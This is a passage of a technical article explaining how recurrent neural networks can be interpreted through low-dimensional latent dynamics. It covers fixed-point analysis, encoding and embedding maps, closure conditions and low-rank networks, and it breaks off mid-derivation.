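# Interpreting recurrent neural networks through low-dimensional latent dynamics: encoding maps, embedding maps and their limits

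## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed their outputs back to one another, so its activity depends on its earlier activity as well as its current input. Engineers use these networks to process sequences, and neuroscientists use them to model brain circuits. Training adjusts the connections until the network's output matches a target, but it does not specify how the network should produce that output. An experimenter can read all one million connections in a trained network of a thousand units and still not know how it solves its task.

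A recurrent network can be treated as a dynamical system, a set of quantities with a rule for how they change over time. Most laboratory tasks require tracking only a few quantities, such as a remembered sign or a running total of evidence, so perhaps a few latent variables are enough to describe the computation. An encoding map would compute these variables from the activity of all the units, and an embedding map would give the input that each unit receives from them. Both ideas grew out of the older practice of searching for fixed points, states in which the network's activity does not change.

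### The network equation

For a network of D units, let r stand for the list of their outputs at one moment, called the activity or the firing rates. A common rule for how r changes, which Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, use for their simulations, is

τ dr/dt = −r + f(Wr + Bu + b)

The left side is the rate of change of the activity times a time constant τ, which sets how fast the units respond. The term −r is a leak: on its own, it makes a unit's output decay toward zero, falling to about 37% of its value in a time τ. The D by D matrix W holds the recurrent weights, with the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i in row i, column j. The external input u reaches the units through the input weights B, and b is a constant bias for each unit. The terms in brackets make up the pre-activation x, the summed input to each unit.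 The nonlinearity f acts on each unit separately and is often the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The network's output is usually a weighted sum of r.

*Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) uses a closely related equation, dx/dt = −x + Wf(x) + Bu, in which the leak acts on x and time is measured in units of τ. Under constant input, the two forms have corresponding fixed points, because substituting r = f(x) turns the fixed-point condition of one into that of the other.

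The nonlinear function f lets a recurrent network with enough units approximate any dynamical system. Without it, the equation would be linear, and its solutions could only decay, grow, oscillate or, with fine tuning, stay constant.

### State space and fixed points

Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, introduce the geometry with a pendulum. Its position and velocity completely describe its state. On a plot of one against the other, the pendulum's state at any moment is a single point. As the pendulum swings without friction, the point traces a closed loop. The plane of all such points is the state space, and the path is a trajectory. A push moves the point off its loop, and when the push ends, the point follows the pendulum's own dynamics from its new location. A network of D units has a state space with D axes, one per unit.

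A fixed point is a state that does not change over time, so dr/dt = 0. The types of fixed point can be pictured with a ball rolling through thick syrup over a landscape. The bottom of a bowl is a stable fixed point, or attractor, because the ball returns there after a nudge. The top of a dome is an unstable fixed point, where the ball can balance but any nudge sends it away. A mountain pass is a saddle, where the ball rolls in along the ridge and falls off into one valley or the other. A valley's basin of attraction is the set of starting places from which the ball ends up in that valley. A line attractor is like a level gutter. The ball rolls down the sides but stays wherever it lands along the bottom, so its position there can store a continuous quantity. A bifurcation is a change in the number or kind of fixed points as a parameter varies. For example, if a tray with two hollows is tilted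 far enough, one hollow flattens out and the ball runs into the other.

Linearising the dynamics near a fixed point r* shows whether it is stable. A small displacement δ from r* obeys dδ/dt = Jδ, where the Jacobian matrix J holds the derivative of each unit's rate of change with respect to each unit's activity. For the equation above, J = (−I + SW)/τ, where I is the identity matrix and S is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of f at the fixed point. A displacement along an eigenvector of J keeps its direction, shrinking if the eigenvalue is negative and growing if it is positive. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and add rotation. An attractor has only eigenvalues with negative real parts, a saddle has some with negative and some with positive real parts, and a line attractor has one eigenvalue of zero along the line and negative ones across it.

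A single unit that excites itself with weight 2 illustrates fixed points, stability and bifurcations. Its activity r follows τ dr/dt = −r + tanh(2r + u), where u is the input. With no input, it has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.96. The derivative of the right-hand side is +1 at zero and about −0.83 at the outer two, so the unit settles at one of the outer points and stays there, which lets it store a sign. With a self-weight below 1, only the fixed point at zero exists, so the memory appears through a bifurcation at a weight of 1. Input can also cause a bifurcation. When u exceeds about 0.53, the negative fixed point vanishes and the unit moves to the positive one. If the input lasts long enough for the unit to pass zero, the unit stays positive after the input ends.

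### Rank, principal components and dimension

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers times a row of numbers. The row gives the weights for summing the incoming activity, and the output is the column scaled by that sum. A rank-K matrix does this with K sums and K patterns, so low-rank weights are well suited to description by a few latent variables.

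The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece has an input pattern, an output pattern and a singular value, and the matrix maps the input pattern to the output pattern multiplied by the singular value. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the output patterns. Keeping only the K pieces with the largest singular values gives the closest rank-K matrix in squared error.

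Principal component analysis applies the same decomposition to data. It starts with a table of every unit's activity at many moments, with each unit's average subtracted. The first principal component is the direction in state space along which the activity varies most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, note that in recordings from hundreds of neurons, far fewer components than neurons almost always account for a large share of the variance. They attribute much of this to the tasks. If activity varies smoothly with a task's few parameters, its dimension has an upper limit that does not rise as more neurons are recorded.

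Counting components measures linear dimension, the size of the smallest flat subspace that contains the activity. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface the activity occupies, and it can be much smaller. A flat circle has linear dimension 2 and intrinsic dimension 1, since one angle θ locates every point. Bending the circle can raise its linear dimension without changing its intrinsic dimension. For example, the curve with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, ½cos 2θ, ½sin 2θ, ⅓cos 3θ, ⅓sin 3θ) spans six dimensions, and each further pair of terms would add two more, but a single angle still locates every point.

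In practice the count also depends on a cut-off. For this bent circle three principal components reach 80% of the variance, a common threshold, while a threshold of 95% calls for five. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, describe a biological case, the head-direction cells of mice. The activity of these cells forms a ring on which position matches the direction of the animal's head, but the ring twists through many more dimensions than a flat one would need. (Their "embedding dimension" is the linear dimension; the term has nothing to do with embedding maps.)

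### Tuning curves and mixed selectivity

Long before anyone recorded populations of neurons, physiologists described each neuron by its tuning curve, which gives its average activity as a function of some variable, such as the angle of a bar on a screen. This worked well in early visual areas, but researchers disagreed about what activity in the motor cortex meant. Some thought it represented the velocity of the hand, while others thought it drove the muscles more directly.

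Many neurons also respond to several variables at once, which is called mixed selectivity. A cell might fire more for rightward motion, more for red, and more before a leftward choice, so its firing rate alone doesn't identify any of them. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021) found such units in trained networks too, in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*. Mixing need not lose information, because if two variables move the population's activity along different directions in state space, a suitable weighted sum over all the units recovers each one.

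### Finding fixed points in trained networks

The flip-flop task is the standard small test of memory in this field. Each input channel is silent except for brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. Each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other channels. A network with three channels therefore needs eight memory states, one for each combination of signs.

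Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on this three-bit version and looked for its fixed points. Simply running a network leads to its attractors, and running its equation backwards in time leads to repellers, but neither leads to saddles. They instead wrote the rate of change as F(x) and minimised

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, so a saddle of the dynamics is a minimum of q like any other. An optimiser may stop at a local minimum, so they started it from 600 states that the network had passed through while doing the task.

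The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and trajectories that started just to either side of such a saddle went to different memories. To check that the network used these saddles, Sussillo and Barak took one transition between memories and increased the size of the input pulse in small steps. The trajectories passed closer and closer to the saddle until the state crossed to the other memory. This arrangement emerged from training, sometimes with more than one saddle between the same pair of memories.

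They also kept slow points, where q was small but not zero. After a bifurcation destroys a pair of fixed points, a slow point can remain where they were and still funnel trajectories through it. Since few tasks need perfect memory, a slow point may work as well as a true fixed point for a network.

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, took the method to an open question about the brain. Two monkeys watched coloured moving dots, and a cue told them whether to judge the colour or the direction of motion. A natural guess is that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, where the decision forms. The recordings, 388 from single neurons and 1,014 from small clusters, did not fit this for motion in either monkey. Strong motion moved the population's activity more when it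 was irrelevant than moderate motion did when it was relevant, yet only the latter had much effect on the choice. (For colour, the data from one of the monkeys were ambiguous.)

The researchers then trained a recurrent network on an analogous task and located its fixed points with the sensory inputs off. In each context, the points formed an approximate line attractor that ended in two attractors, one per choice. Evidence moved the state along the line, and a second direction, the selection vector, determined which inputs counted as evidence. The selection vector is the left eigenvector of J for the eigenvalue near zero.

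In a two-dimensional example, the line attractor lies along the first axis and a pulse of motion displaces the state by δ = (1, 1). In the motion context, suppose dδ₁/dt = δ₂ and dδ₂/dt = −δ₂. The second coordinate then decays to zero while adding 1 to the first, leaving the state 2 units along the line. In the colour context, suppose dδ₁/dt = −δ₂ instead. The same decay now subtracts 1, and the state returns to its position before the pulse. The selection vectors are (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context, and their dot products with the pulse, 2 and 0, give the final displacements along the line. In general, the selection vector s satisfies sᵀJ = 0, so s·δ stays constant while the state relaxes.

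This establishes how the trained network could select an input, but it is less certain as an explanation of how the monkeys do so. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to prefrontal recordings and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. One changed the recurrent dynamics with context, and the other subtly changed the inputs.

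### What fixed points leave out

Fixed-point analysis remains a standard tool. The review *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that networks trained on one task can have very different weights but the same layout of fixed points, which suggests that the layout captures something about the task's solution. But each linearisation is accurate only near its own fixed point. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) tried to reproduce whole trajectories by switching between the linear systems of the nearest fixed points. The method doesn't determine which fixed point governs a given state, and errors accumulated until the predicted path diverged. For the standard method, they had to restart from the network's true state at every step.

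Fixed points also don't show where one basin of attraction ends and the next begins. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, trained a three-unit network on the two-bit flip-flop and computed those boundaries. A push aimed across the boundary moved the network to the desired memory, while a push of the same size aimed straight at that memory did not. They also constructed a system with two stable oscillations and no fixed point anywhere on the boundary between them, so minimising q does not help find that boundary.

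When the input changes, the fixed points move with it. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent model, on image classification. The model's fixed point shifts at every step, and its state lags behind. On average, the state was 41.4 away from the current fixed point and 5.9 away from the previous one.

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) derives a low-dimensional equation that holds between the fixed points as well as near them, for a 100-unit network on the context-dependent decision task. With the sensory input held constant, a fifth-degree polynomial in a single variable reproduced the network's choices, with a trajectory error of about 0.03. It captures both choices and the unstable point between them, which no single linear system can do. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues also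 reinterpret the "line attractor" as a slow path into one stable point when the input is off. On their account, evidence affects the choice by moving the boundary between the two basins, so the direction in which the input pushes the state does not determine the choice by itself.

Their polynomial describes motion along one curve through state space, with coefficients fitted to simulated trajectories. Dinc and colleagues instead derived latent variables directly from the weights of a rank-two network trained on the two-bit flip-flop task. These variables, two weighted sums of the activity, followed a self-contained set of equations across the whole plane, even far from the four attractors. According to the same equations, a constant input on one channel would make two of the four memories disappear.

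## How the encoding and embedding maps are defined

The two latent variables of the flip-flop network were useful because their equations involved only these variables and the input. Most summaries of a network's activity lack this property. For example, the average activity of all the units usually changes at a rate that depends on which units are active, so the current average does not determine later averages. Dinc and colleagues include this property in their definition of a latent dynamical system.

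### The two maps and the closure condition

Their definition connects the activity r of D units to K latent variables κ, where K is much smaller than D, through an encoding map φ and an embedding map E:

κ = φ(r)

τ dr/dt = −r + E(κ, u)

The encoding map must be differentiable. Apart from the leak, each unit's activity changes only through its drive, which is that unit's entry in E(κ, u). The drive depends on the network's activity only through κ, however many incoming connections the unit has.

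The latent variables must also be closed. By the chain rule, their rate of change is

dκ/dt = ∇φ(r) [−r + E(κ, u)] / τ

where ∇φ(r) is the K by D matrix of derivatives of the latent variables with respect to the units' activity. The activity appears explicitly on the right. Closure means that it has no effect there beyond its effect on κ, so that dκ/dt = g(κ, u) for some function g.

A useless encoding can pass this test. If φ returns 3 for every pattern of activity, then dκ/dt = 0, a closed equation, and the units only smooth their input. Dinc and colleagues therefore reserve the name "latent processing unit" for closed latent variables whose parameters can also be tuned to approximate any K-dimensional dynamical system. This requirement concerns a family of networks, so examining one trained network cannot show that it is met.

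The embedding map determines how fast the activity changes but only partly determines the activity itself. Suppose two units have the same time constant and κ is their average, so N = (½, ½). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have κ = 0.5, so they receive the same drive, and κ evolves identically from either one. The difference between the two states decays, with about 5% left after three time constants. In a network of 1,000 units with two linearly encoded latent variables, the states that share one value of κ form a flat 998-dimensional set.

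Solving the second equation shows what the activity does contain:

r(t) = (1/τ) ∫ e^(−(t−s)/τ) E(κ(s), u(s)) ds

with the integral running over all past times s up to t. The activity is a fading average of recent drives. If κ and the input change slowly compared with τ, the drive is nearly constant over the period that matters, and r is close to E(κ, u). Only in this limit does each unit have a fixed tuning curve over the latent variables. When κ changes about as fast as the units can respond, the activity also depends on where κ has just been.

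### Why a static decoder leaves the dynamics open

Autoencoders, which compress data into a few variables and reconstruct the data from them, use a different second map. Theirs is a static decoder, r = G(κ), which gives the activity itself instead of its rate of change. Differentiating it gives dr/dt = ∇G(κ) dκ/dt, and differentiating the encoding map gives dκ/dt = ∇φ(r) dr/dt. Put together, these become

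dr/dt = ∇G(κ) ∇φ(r) dr/dt

which is true of any motion along the surface that the decoder describes. Suppose two units always have activity (cos θ, sin θ), and the latent variable is the angle θ. The decoder reconstructs the activity perfectly whether θ stands still, rotates steadily or swings back and forth. It cannot predict which of these will happen next.

A separate rule for the latent variables, dκ/dt = g(κ), fills the gap. Dinc and colleagues show that the decoder and the rule can then be combined into an embedding map of their own kind:

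E(κ) = G(κ) + τ ∇G(κ) g(κ)

For the two units on the circle, with θ advancing at a constant rate ω, the drive is (cos θ − τω sin θ, sin θ + τω cos θ). This drive points slightly ahead of the current state, which makes up for the lag the leak would otherwise cause.

Dinc and colleagues conclude that their definition includes every static model with closed latent dynamics. This holds for states on the decoder's surface but can fail elsewhere. For example, if the two units are moved out to a circle of radius 2, the same drive turns the angle at ω/2. Two states with the same θ can therefore move at different angular speeds, so the dynamics of θ are no longer closed. This matters for experiments that stimulate neurons, because stimulation can easily produce activity that the decoder was not required to reconstruct.

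### Linear encoding and the role of the time constant

With a linear encoding, κ = Nr, closure takes one step. Multiplying the equation for r by N gives

τ dκ/dt = −κ + N E(κ, u)

and the activity has disappeared. The embedding map can be any function at all. What makes the step work is that every unit leaks at the same rate, so the weighted sum of the leaks is just the leak of the weighted sum.

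When the units have unequal time constants, κ alone no longer determines how fast the leak changes it. Suppose the two units from before have time constants 1 and 2, and N is still (½, ½). At (1, 0), the leak changes κ at a rate of −½ × 1 = −0.5. At (0, 1), the rate is −½ × ½ = −0.25. Both states have κ = 0.5, so no function of κ can give both rates. With no drive, κ would fall by time 2 to 0.07 from the first state and to 0.18 from the second.

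Comparing states with equal κ is enough to determine whether the latent dynamics are closed. *Characterization of Exact Lumpability for Vector Fields on Smooth Manifolds* (Horstmeyer and Atay, 2016) proved that a smooth reduction to fewer variables, with a derivative of full rank everywhere, has closed dynamics exactly when all states that share the values of those variables also share the variables' rates of change. For a linear encoding of leaky units, the test compares the rank of N with the rank of a larger matrix, formed by stacking under N a copy of N with each column divided by the corresponding unit's time constant. If the ranks are equal, the latent variables are closed for every embedding map. In the example, the rows (½, ½) and (½, ¼) are independent, so the rank rises from 1 to 2.

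The same check suggests that a network with two types of unit, fast and slow, can be handled by splitting each latent variable into the part that comes from fast units and the part that comes from slow ones. Each part leaks at a single rate, and the drive depends on their sum, so the system is closed again with at most 2K variables. This doesn't help when every unit has its own time constant, because the number of variables can then reach D.

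In that case closure can still hold approximately. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, bounded the error in the latent variables' rate of change for a broad class of networks in which each unit responds to its own state and to a weighted sum of the others. Their latent variables were the activity along the n leading input patterns in the singular value decomposition of W. The bound has two terms. One is proportional to the largest singular value left out and vanishes when n reaches the rank of W. The other comes from the units' own decay and can remain even then, unless all units decay at the same rate. They also reduced a trained recurrent network of 669 units with equal decay rates, after shrinking its singular values to lower its rank. The reduced equations recovered the full network's repeating cycle as n approached the rank. Biological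 neurons have different time constants, so a closed linear description of a brain circuit is at best an approximation of this kind.

### Linear and nonlinear maps

Nonlinearity can enter through the encoding map, the embedding map or both. If both are linear, with E(κ) = Mκ and no input, the latent variables obey

τ dκ/dt = (NM − I)κ

Like any linear system, this one can only decay, grow, oscillate or stay constant, so it cannot settle into one of two memories depending on where it starts.

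A worked case in *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) shows what such a system can do with an input. The network has linear units and rank-one weights, so M is a single column and N a single row, and one input arrives through the weights B. Activity that starts at zero never leaves the plane spanned by B and M, and can be written r = aB + bM. In units of τ, the two coordinates obey

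da/dt = −a + u

db/dt = −b + (NB)a + (NM)b

The first variable is a smoothed copy of the input. The second accumulates the first, and it decays more slowly the closer the number NM is to 1. At NM = 0.9, it decays ten times more slowly than the activity of a single unit would.

The weighted sum κ = Nr obeys dκ/dt = −(1 − NM)κ + (NB)u, which depends only on κ and the input u. One latent variable is therefore enough to predict the recurrent drive, but reconstructing all the units' activity requires both coordinates.

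#### Linear encoding with a nonlinear embedding

Setting E(κ, u) = f(Mκ + Bu + b) gives back the network equation from the start, with W = MN, a factorisation that the next section takes up. The latent variables obey

τ dκ/dt = −κ + N f(Mκ + Bu + b)

The last term has the form of a feedforward network with one hidden layer. It takes κ and u as inputs, passes them through D hidden units and outputs K weighted sums. A classical theorem states that such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough hidden units and an f that is not a polynomial. To obtain some desired dynamics dκ/dt = g(κ, u), one chooses the weights so that

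N f(Mκ + Bu + b) ≈ κ + τ g(κ, u)

The κ on the right cancels the leak and leaves g. Dinc and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that the latent variables can approximate any K-dimensional system as D grows. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) extends low-rank networks to noisy latent dynamics, including systems that switch at random between attractors or cycle through them.

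The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't specify how many units are needed or guarantee that training will find the weights. It also concerns the rate of change, where a small error can have large effects over time. For example, even a very small error usually breaks a line attractor into a few isolated fixed points, with slow drift between them.

Slow latent variables are hard to build from fast units. Dinc and colleagues built networks with one latent variable, two attractors and units with a time constant of 1 millisecond. They drew each unit's encoding and embedding weights at random from a correlated Gaussian distribution chosen to give the desired dynamics in an infinitely large network. When the latent variable was meant to evolve over seconds, networks of 1,000 units behaved very differently from one another, and it took about a million units for the networks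 to behave reliably.

Near κ = 0, where the state moves away toward one attractor or the other, they calculated the relative error in its growth rate as

(1 + τ_κ/τ) × √(1 + ρ²)/ρ × 1/√D

Here τ_κ is the time constant of the latent variable, and ρ is the correlation between a unit's encoding and embedding weights. With ρ = 0.7 and a latent variable 100 times slower than the units, the expression gives about 560% for 1,000 units and 18% for a million. The growth rate is so sensitive because the recurrent drive must exceed the leak by only 1%. If τ_κ doubles, the network needs about four times as many units for the same accuracy.

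A network can have slow dynamics with far fewer than a million units. The self-exciting unit described earlier would have them with a self-weight of 1.01, because activity near zero would then grow with a time constant of 100τ. But lowering that one weight by 1% would destroy both memories. A large network can have slow dynamics even if its individual weights are imprecise. Training can produce slow dynamics in smaller networks by adjusting the weights together.

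#### Nonlinear encodings

If the encoding is nonlinear and the embedding linear, the drive is Mκ. When κ changes slowly, the activity is also close to Mκ, so it lies near a flat subspace of at most K dimensions. Dinc and colleagues write that they do not know whether any maps of this type give closed latent variables.

Some nonlinear encodings give closed latent dynamics. Let κ = tanh(Nr), with tanh acting separately on each of the K weighted sums s = Nr. The sums obey τ ds/dt = −s + NM tanh(s), which is closed. Since tanh is invertible, κ determines s, so the dynamics of κ are closed too. With one latent variable and NM greater than 1, this network has two memories. But the encoding is equivalent to a linear one, because the same network can be described by the linear latent variables s and the nonlinear embedding M tanh(s). Part of the difference between the two classes therefore lies in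 the choice of variables.

Closed dynamics are harder to obtain for encodings that cannot be relabelled in this way. The angle θ of two units' activity is an example, because states with the same angle form a ray from the origin, while states with the same weighted sum form a full line. For any drive E(θ), the angle changes at a rate proportional to the component of the drive perpendicular to the ray, divided by the distance from the origin. This rate is independent of the distance only if that component is zero, in which case the angle never changes. An angle can follow closed dynamics if the activity stays on one circle, as in the decoder example, but not over the whole plane.

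Horstmeyer and Atay's test can also confirm or reject a proposed nonlinear encoding, but it does not provide a general way to find one. Thibeault and colleagues, who also restrict themselves to linear reductions, describe finding suitable nonlinear variables as much harder than finding linear ones. A practical advantage of linear encoding is that closure follows automatically when the time constants are equal.

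### How far the latent variables are determined

Even with a linear encoding, a network's latent variables are not unique. For any invertible K by K matrix S, we can replace the variables κ with Sκ by changing N to SN and M to MS⁻¹. The weights stay the same because MS⁻¹SN = MN, so every unit behaves as before. The new variables are closed whenever the old ones were.

If nonlinear encodings were allowed, any smooth invertible transformation of the latent variables would be equally valid. A latent variable that changes at a steady rate could be turned into one that speeds up and slows down, and no recording could show which was right. Requiring linearity leaves only the choice of S. This requirement is a convention, though, because a nonlinear description of the same network can be equally accurate, as the tanh example showed.

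A change of basis preserves the number of fixed points, their stability, the eigenvalues of the latent dynamics around them and the encoding subspace. It can change distances and angles in a plot of the latent variables, as well as the apparent selectivity of single units. For example, a unit driven by κ₁ alone depends equally on both variables when they are redefined as κ₁ + κ₂ and κ₁ − κ₂, so it appears mixed-selective. Only a unit whose embedding weights are all zero looks the same in every basis.

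An experimenter can use the task to choose a basis. For their flip-flop networks, Dinc and colleagues started from the singular value decomposition of W, which gives one pair of matrices M and N. They sampled 4,000 moments of activity and regressed the network's outputs on Nr. The regression coefficients formed S, and after the change of basis each latent variable approximately matched one output. A statement such as "this unit is tuned to the second bit" has a definite meaning in this basis. The procedure works because a K-bit task has K outputs. With fewer outputs than latent variables, the regression would leave some of the basis undetermined.

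Another approach chooses a basis using the statistics of the latent variables. *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics* (2025) fits the latent variables in groups and penalises dependence between the groups. This requires no labelled task variables, but the groups may not correspond to anything the experimenter controlled or measured.

### Reading nonlinear outputs with a weighted sum

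Muscles and other brain areas receive signals through synapses, and the simplest model of what they can extract is a weighted sum of activity. Many tasks need more than a weighted sum of the latent variables. Suppose a two-bit flip-flop network must output +1 when its two remembered signs agree and −1 when they differ. If the latent variables κ₁ and κ₂ store these signs as ±1, the correct output is their product. No weighted sum of κ₁ and κ₂ plus a constant c can produce it. The weighted sum averages to zero over the two agreeing states, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so c would have to be 1. It also averages to zero over the two differing states, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so c would have to be −1.

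Dinc and colleagues' solution is to make the output a latent variable. If o = h(κ) for a differentiable function h, then

do/dt = ∇h(κ) · g(κ, u)

The right side depends only on κ and u, so κ and o together form a closed system of K + 1 dimensions. By the approximation theorem, a large enough network can implement this system with a linear encoding. A weighted sum of the network's activity then gives o. Repeating the step for B outputs gives a system of K + B dimensions. For the agreement task, the third variable changes at the rate κ₂ dκ₁/dt + κ₁ dκ₂/dt.

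If noise or an imperfect fit makes o differ from h(κ) in this construction, the error persists because the two change at the same rate. Adding a term proportional to h(κ) − o to the equation for o makes the error decay. The enlarged system remains closed, so the theorem still applies.

The theorem concerns what networks can be built to do, and does not guarantee that a particular trained network makes its outputs linearly readable. Dinc and colleagues point out that adding the extra dimensions may require different weights and change the tuning of the units.

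A nonlinear embedding can sometimes produce the required output without such changes. Suppose two units output zero for negative input and pass positive input unchanged. One receives κ₁ + κ₂ and the other −κ₁ − κ₂, and neither needs to influence κ. Once the memories have been steady for a few time constants, the two units' activities sum to 2 when the signs of κ₁ and κ₂ agree and 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives the required output.

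Any weighted sum of activity, wr, can be added as a latent variable, because it obeys τ d(wr)/dt = −wr + wE(κ, u), which depends only on wr, κ and the input u. Requiring the latent dynamics to be closed therefore does not fix the number of latent variables, K. Analysts usually want the smallest closed set that still determines the recurrent drive.

Dinc and colleagues also prove that the linear readouts that depend on κ alone are those whose weights lie in the encoding subspace. Since a change of basis leaves that subspace unchanged, a downstream area can learn such a readout directly from the activity, without computing the latent variables or choosing a basis for them.

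### Linear and nonlinear decoding in mice

Dinc and colleagues tested whether weighted sums suffice in the cortex by reanalysing calcium-imaging recordings from six mice performing a Go/NoGo task. Each mouse saw a moving grating, horizontal or vertical, for two seconds. After a half-second delay, it had to lick a spout for one orientation and refrain for the other. The recordings covered up to eight cortical regions and averaged 3,595 ± 989 neurons and 1,296 ± 379 correct trials per mouse.

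Each decoder predicted whether a correct trial was Go or NoGo from one region's average activity during one part of the trial. The analysis divided the trials into three sets. Partial least squares used the first set to find a few weighted sums of activity that best predicted the trial type. The second set was used to train the decoders on those sums, and the third to test them. Two decoders were linear (logistic regression and a linear discriminant) and two were nonlinear (a random forest and a quadratic discriminant).

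With three weighted sums, the linear decoders did slightly better than the nonlinear ones, probably because the nonlinear ones overfitted. With more sums, the two kinds were nearly equal, and accuracy stopped improving by about ten sums. Earlier work on the primary visual cortex suggests why the two kinds were so close. Activity there varied from trial to trial in much the same way for both stimuli, and a quadratic discriminant has no advantage over a linear one when two classes have the same covariance.

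The result is good evidence that trial type is linearly available in these regions, but it is a weak test of whether linear readouts are sufficient in general. Every decoder received activity that a linear method had already reduced, so information that only a nonlinear decoder could extract might have been lost. Linear decoding was also likely to succeed on this task because the stimulus and the response always go together on correct trials, and a region that represents either one will reveal the trial type. Dinc and colleagues acknowledge that successful decoding does not establish that another brain area uses the information. A task in which mice judge whether two successive gratings match would be more demanding, since the answer depends on a combination of stimuli, like agreement between the two flip-flop bits. The nonlinear decoders would need to receive the activity before any linear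 reduction.

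## Low-rank networks, where both maps can be written down

A low-rank network's weight matrix factors as W = MN, where M is the D by K embedding matrix and N is the K by D encoding matrix. The weights therefore provide an encoding map that gives closed latent dynamics, which an analyst has to search for in most recurrent networks. For 1,000 units, a full weight matrix has a million entries, while the two factors of a rank-two matrix have 4,000 in total.

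*Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017) studied networks whose weights were the sum of a low-rank part and a random part. Random weights alone produce stereotyped responses to input and high-dimensional spontaneous activity, and adding the low-rank part makes many more computations possible. Later studies often drop the random part, which makes the equations much easier to solve.

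If only W is known, its singular value decomposition gives the factors M and N. In *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network models*, Valente, Ostojic and Pillow (2021) put the output patterns into M and the input patterns, multiplied by their singular values, into N.

### The rate form and a one-bit memory

The network equation used so far, in which the leak acts on the activity r, is called the rate form. With W = MN, the activity enters the nonlinearity only through the K sums κ = Nr, and multiplying both sides by N gives the closed equation derived earlier:

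τ dκ/dt = −κ + N f(Mκ + Bu + b)

It holds from any starting state. The encoding map is Nr and the embedding map is f(Mκ + Bu + b), and neither requires fitting.

A small example has one latent variable, embedding weights of 2 for every unit, encoding weights of 1/D for every unit, f = tanh and no input. Every connection then has strength 2/D, and κ is the average activity. The latent equation is

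τ dκ/dt = −κ + tanh(2κ)

This is the equation of the self-exciting unit described earlier, but here it governs the average of a population. The fixed points are the same, an unstable one at 0 and stable ones near ±0.957, so the population stores one bit. A small displacement from 0 grows by a factor of e in each time τ, while a small displacement from either stable point shrinks with a time constant of 1.2τ.

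An input pulse flips the memory as it did for the single unit. If every unit receives an input of 1, the pulse must last about 2.2τ to move κ from −0.957 past zero.

Spreading the memory over many units protects it from damage. Removing a fraction p of the units changes the latent equation to τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1 − p) tanh(2κ), whose right-hand side has slope 1 − 2p at zero, so the two memories survive until half the units are gone. Removing 30% of the units moves them inward to about ±0.57.

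### The current form and its remainder

Many studies, including Sussillo and Barak's, instead apply the leak to the pre-activation x:

τ dx/dt = −x + W f(x) + Bu + b

This is called the current form because x resembles the total electrical current flowing into a neuron. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) reduced the current form to a few latent variables for networks of any size.

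When W = MN, the recurrent term is M times the K numbers N f(x), so the recurrent connections can push x only along the columns of M. The input can push it only along the columns of B. Nothing maintains x in any other direction, apart from the constant offset b. This suggests splitting x into four parts:

x = Mκ + Bv + b + x⊥

The remainder x⊥ is at right angles to the columns of M and B. If those columns are linearly independent, substituting this sum into the network equation and matching terms gives

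τ dκ/dt = −κ + N f(Mκ + Bv + b + x⊥)

τ dv/dt = −v + u

τ dx⊥/dt = −x⊥

The second equation makes v a smoothed copy of the input, and the third makes the remainder, x⊥, decay with time constant τ. While x⊥ is nonzero, the first equation depends on it as well as on κ and the input, so the equation for κ is not closed. Once x⊥ is zero, it stays zero, and κ obeys the same equation as in the rate form, with v in place of u.

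The remainder can change which memory the network settles in. In the current form of the one-bit network with 1,000 units, if κ starts at 0.1 and there is no remainder, κ rises at about 0.10 per τ and the network settles in the positive memory. Adding 9 to the pre-activations of 100 units and subtracting 1 from those of the other 900 leaves κ at 0.1, because the changes sum to zero and are therefore at right angles to M. But tanh saturates, so the 100 strongly excited units do not offset the 900 inhibited ones, and the average output is about −0.50. κ then falls at 0.60 per τ, crosses zero within 0.2τ, and the network settles in the negative memory.

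In the rate form, states with the same Nr give the same κ from then on, so no change of this kind could flip the memory. But in the current form, the nonlinearity acts on each unit's remainder before the weighted sum.

### Converting one form into the other

With constant input, a substitution turns the rate form into the current form. Let x = Wr + Bu + b, the quantity inside the nonlinearity. Since only r changes over time,

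τ dx/dt = W(−r + f(x)) = −x + W f(x) + Bu + b

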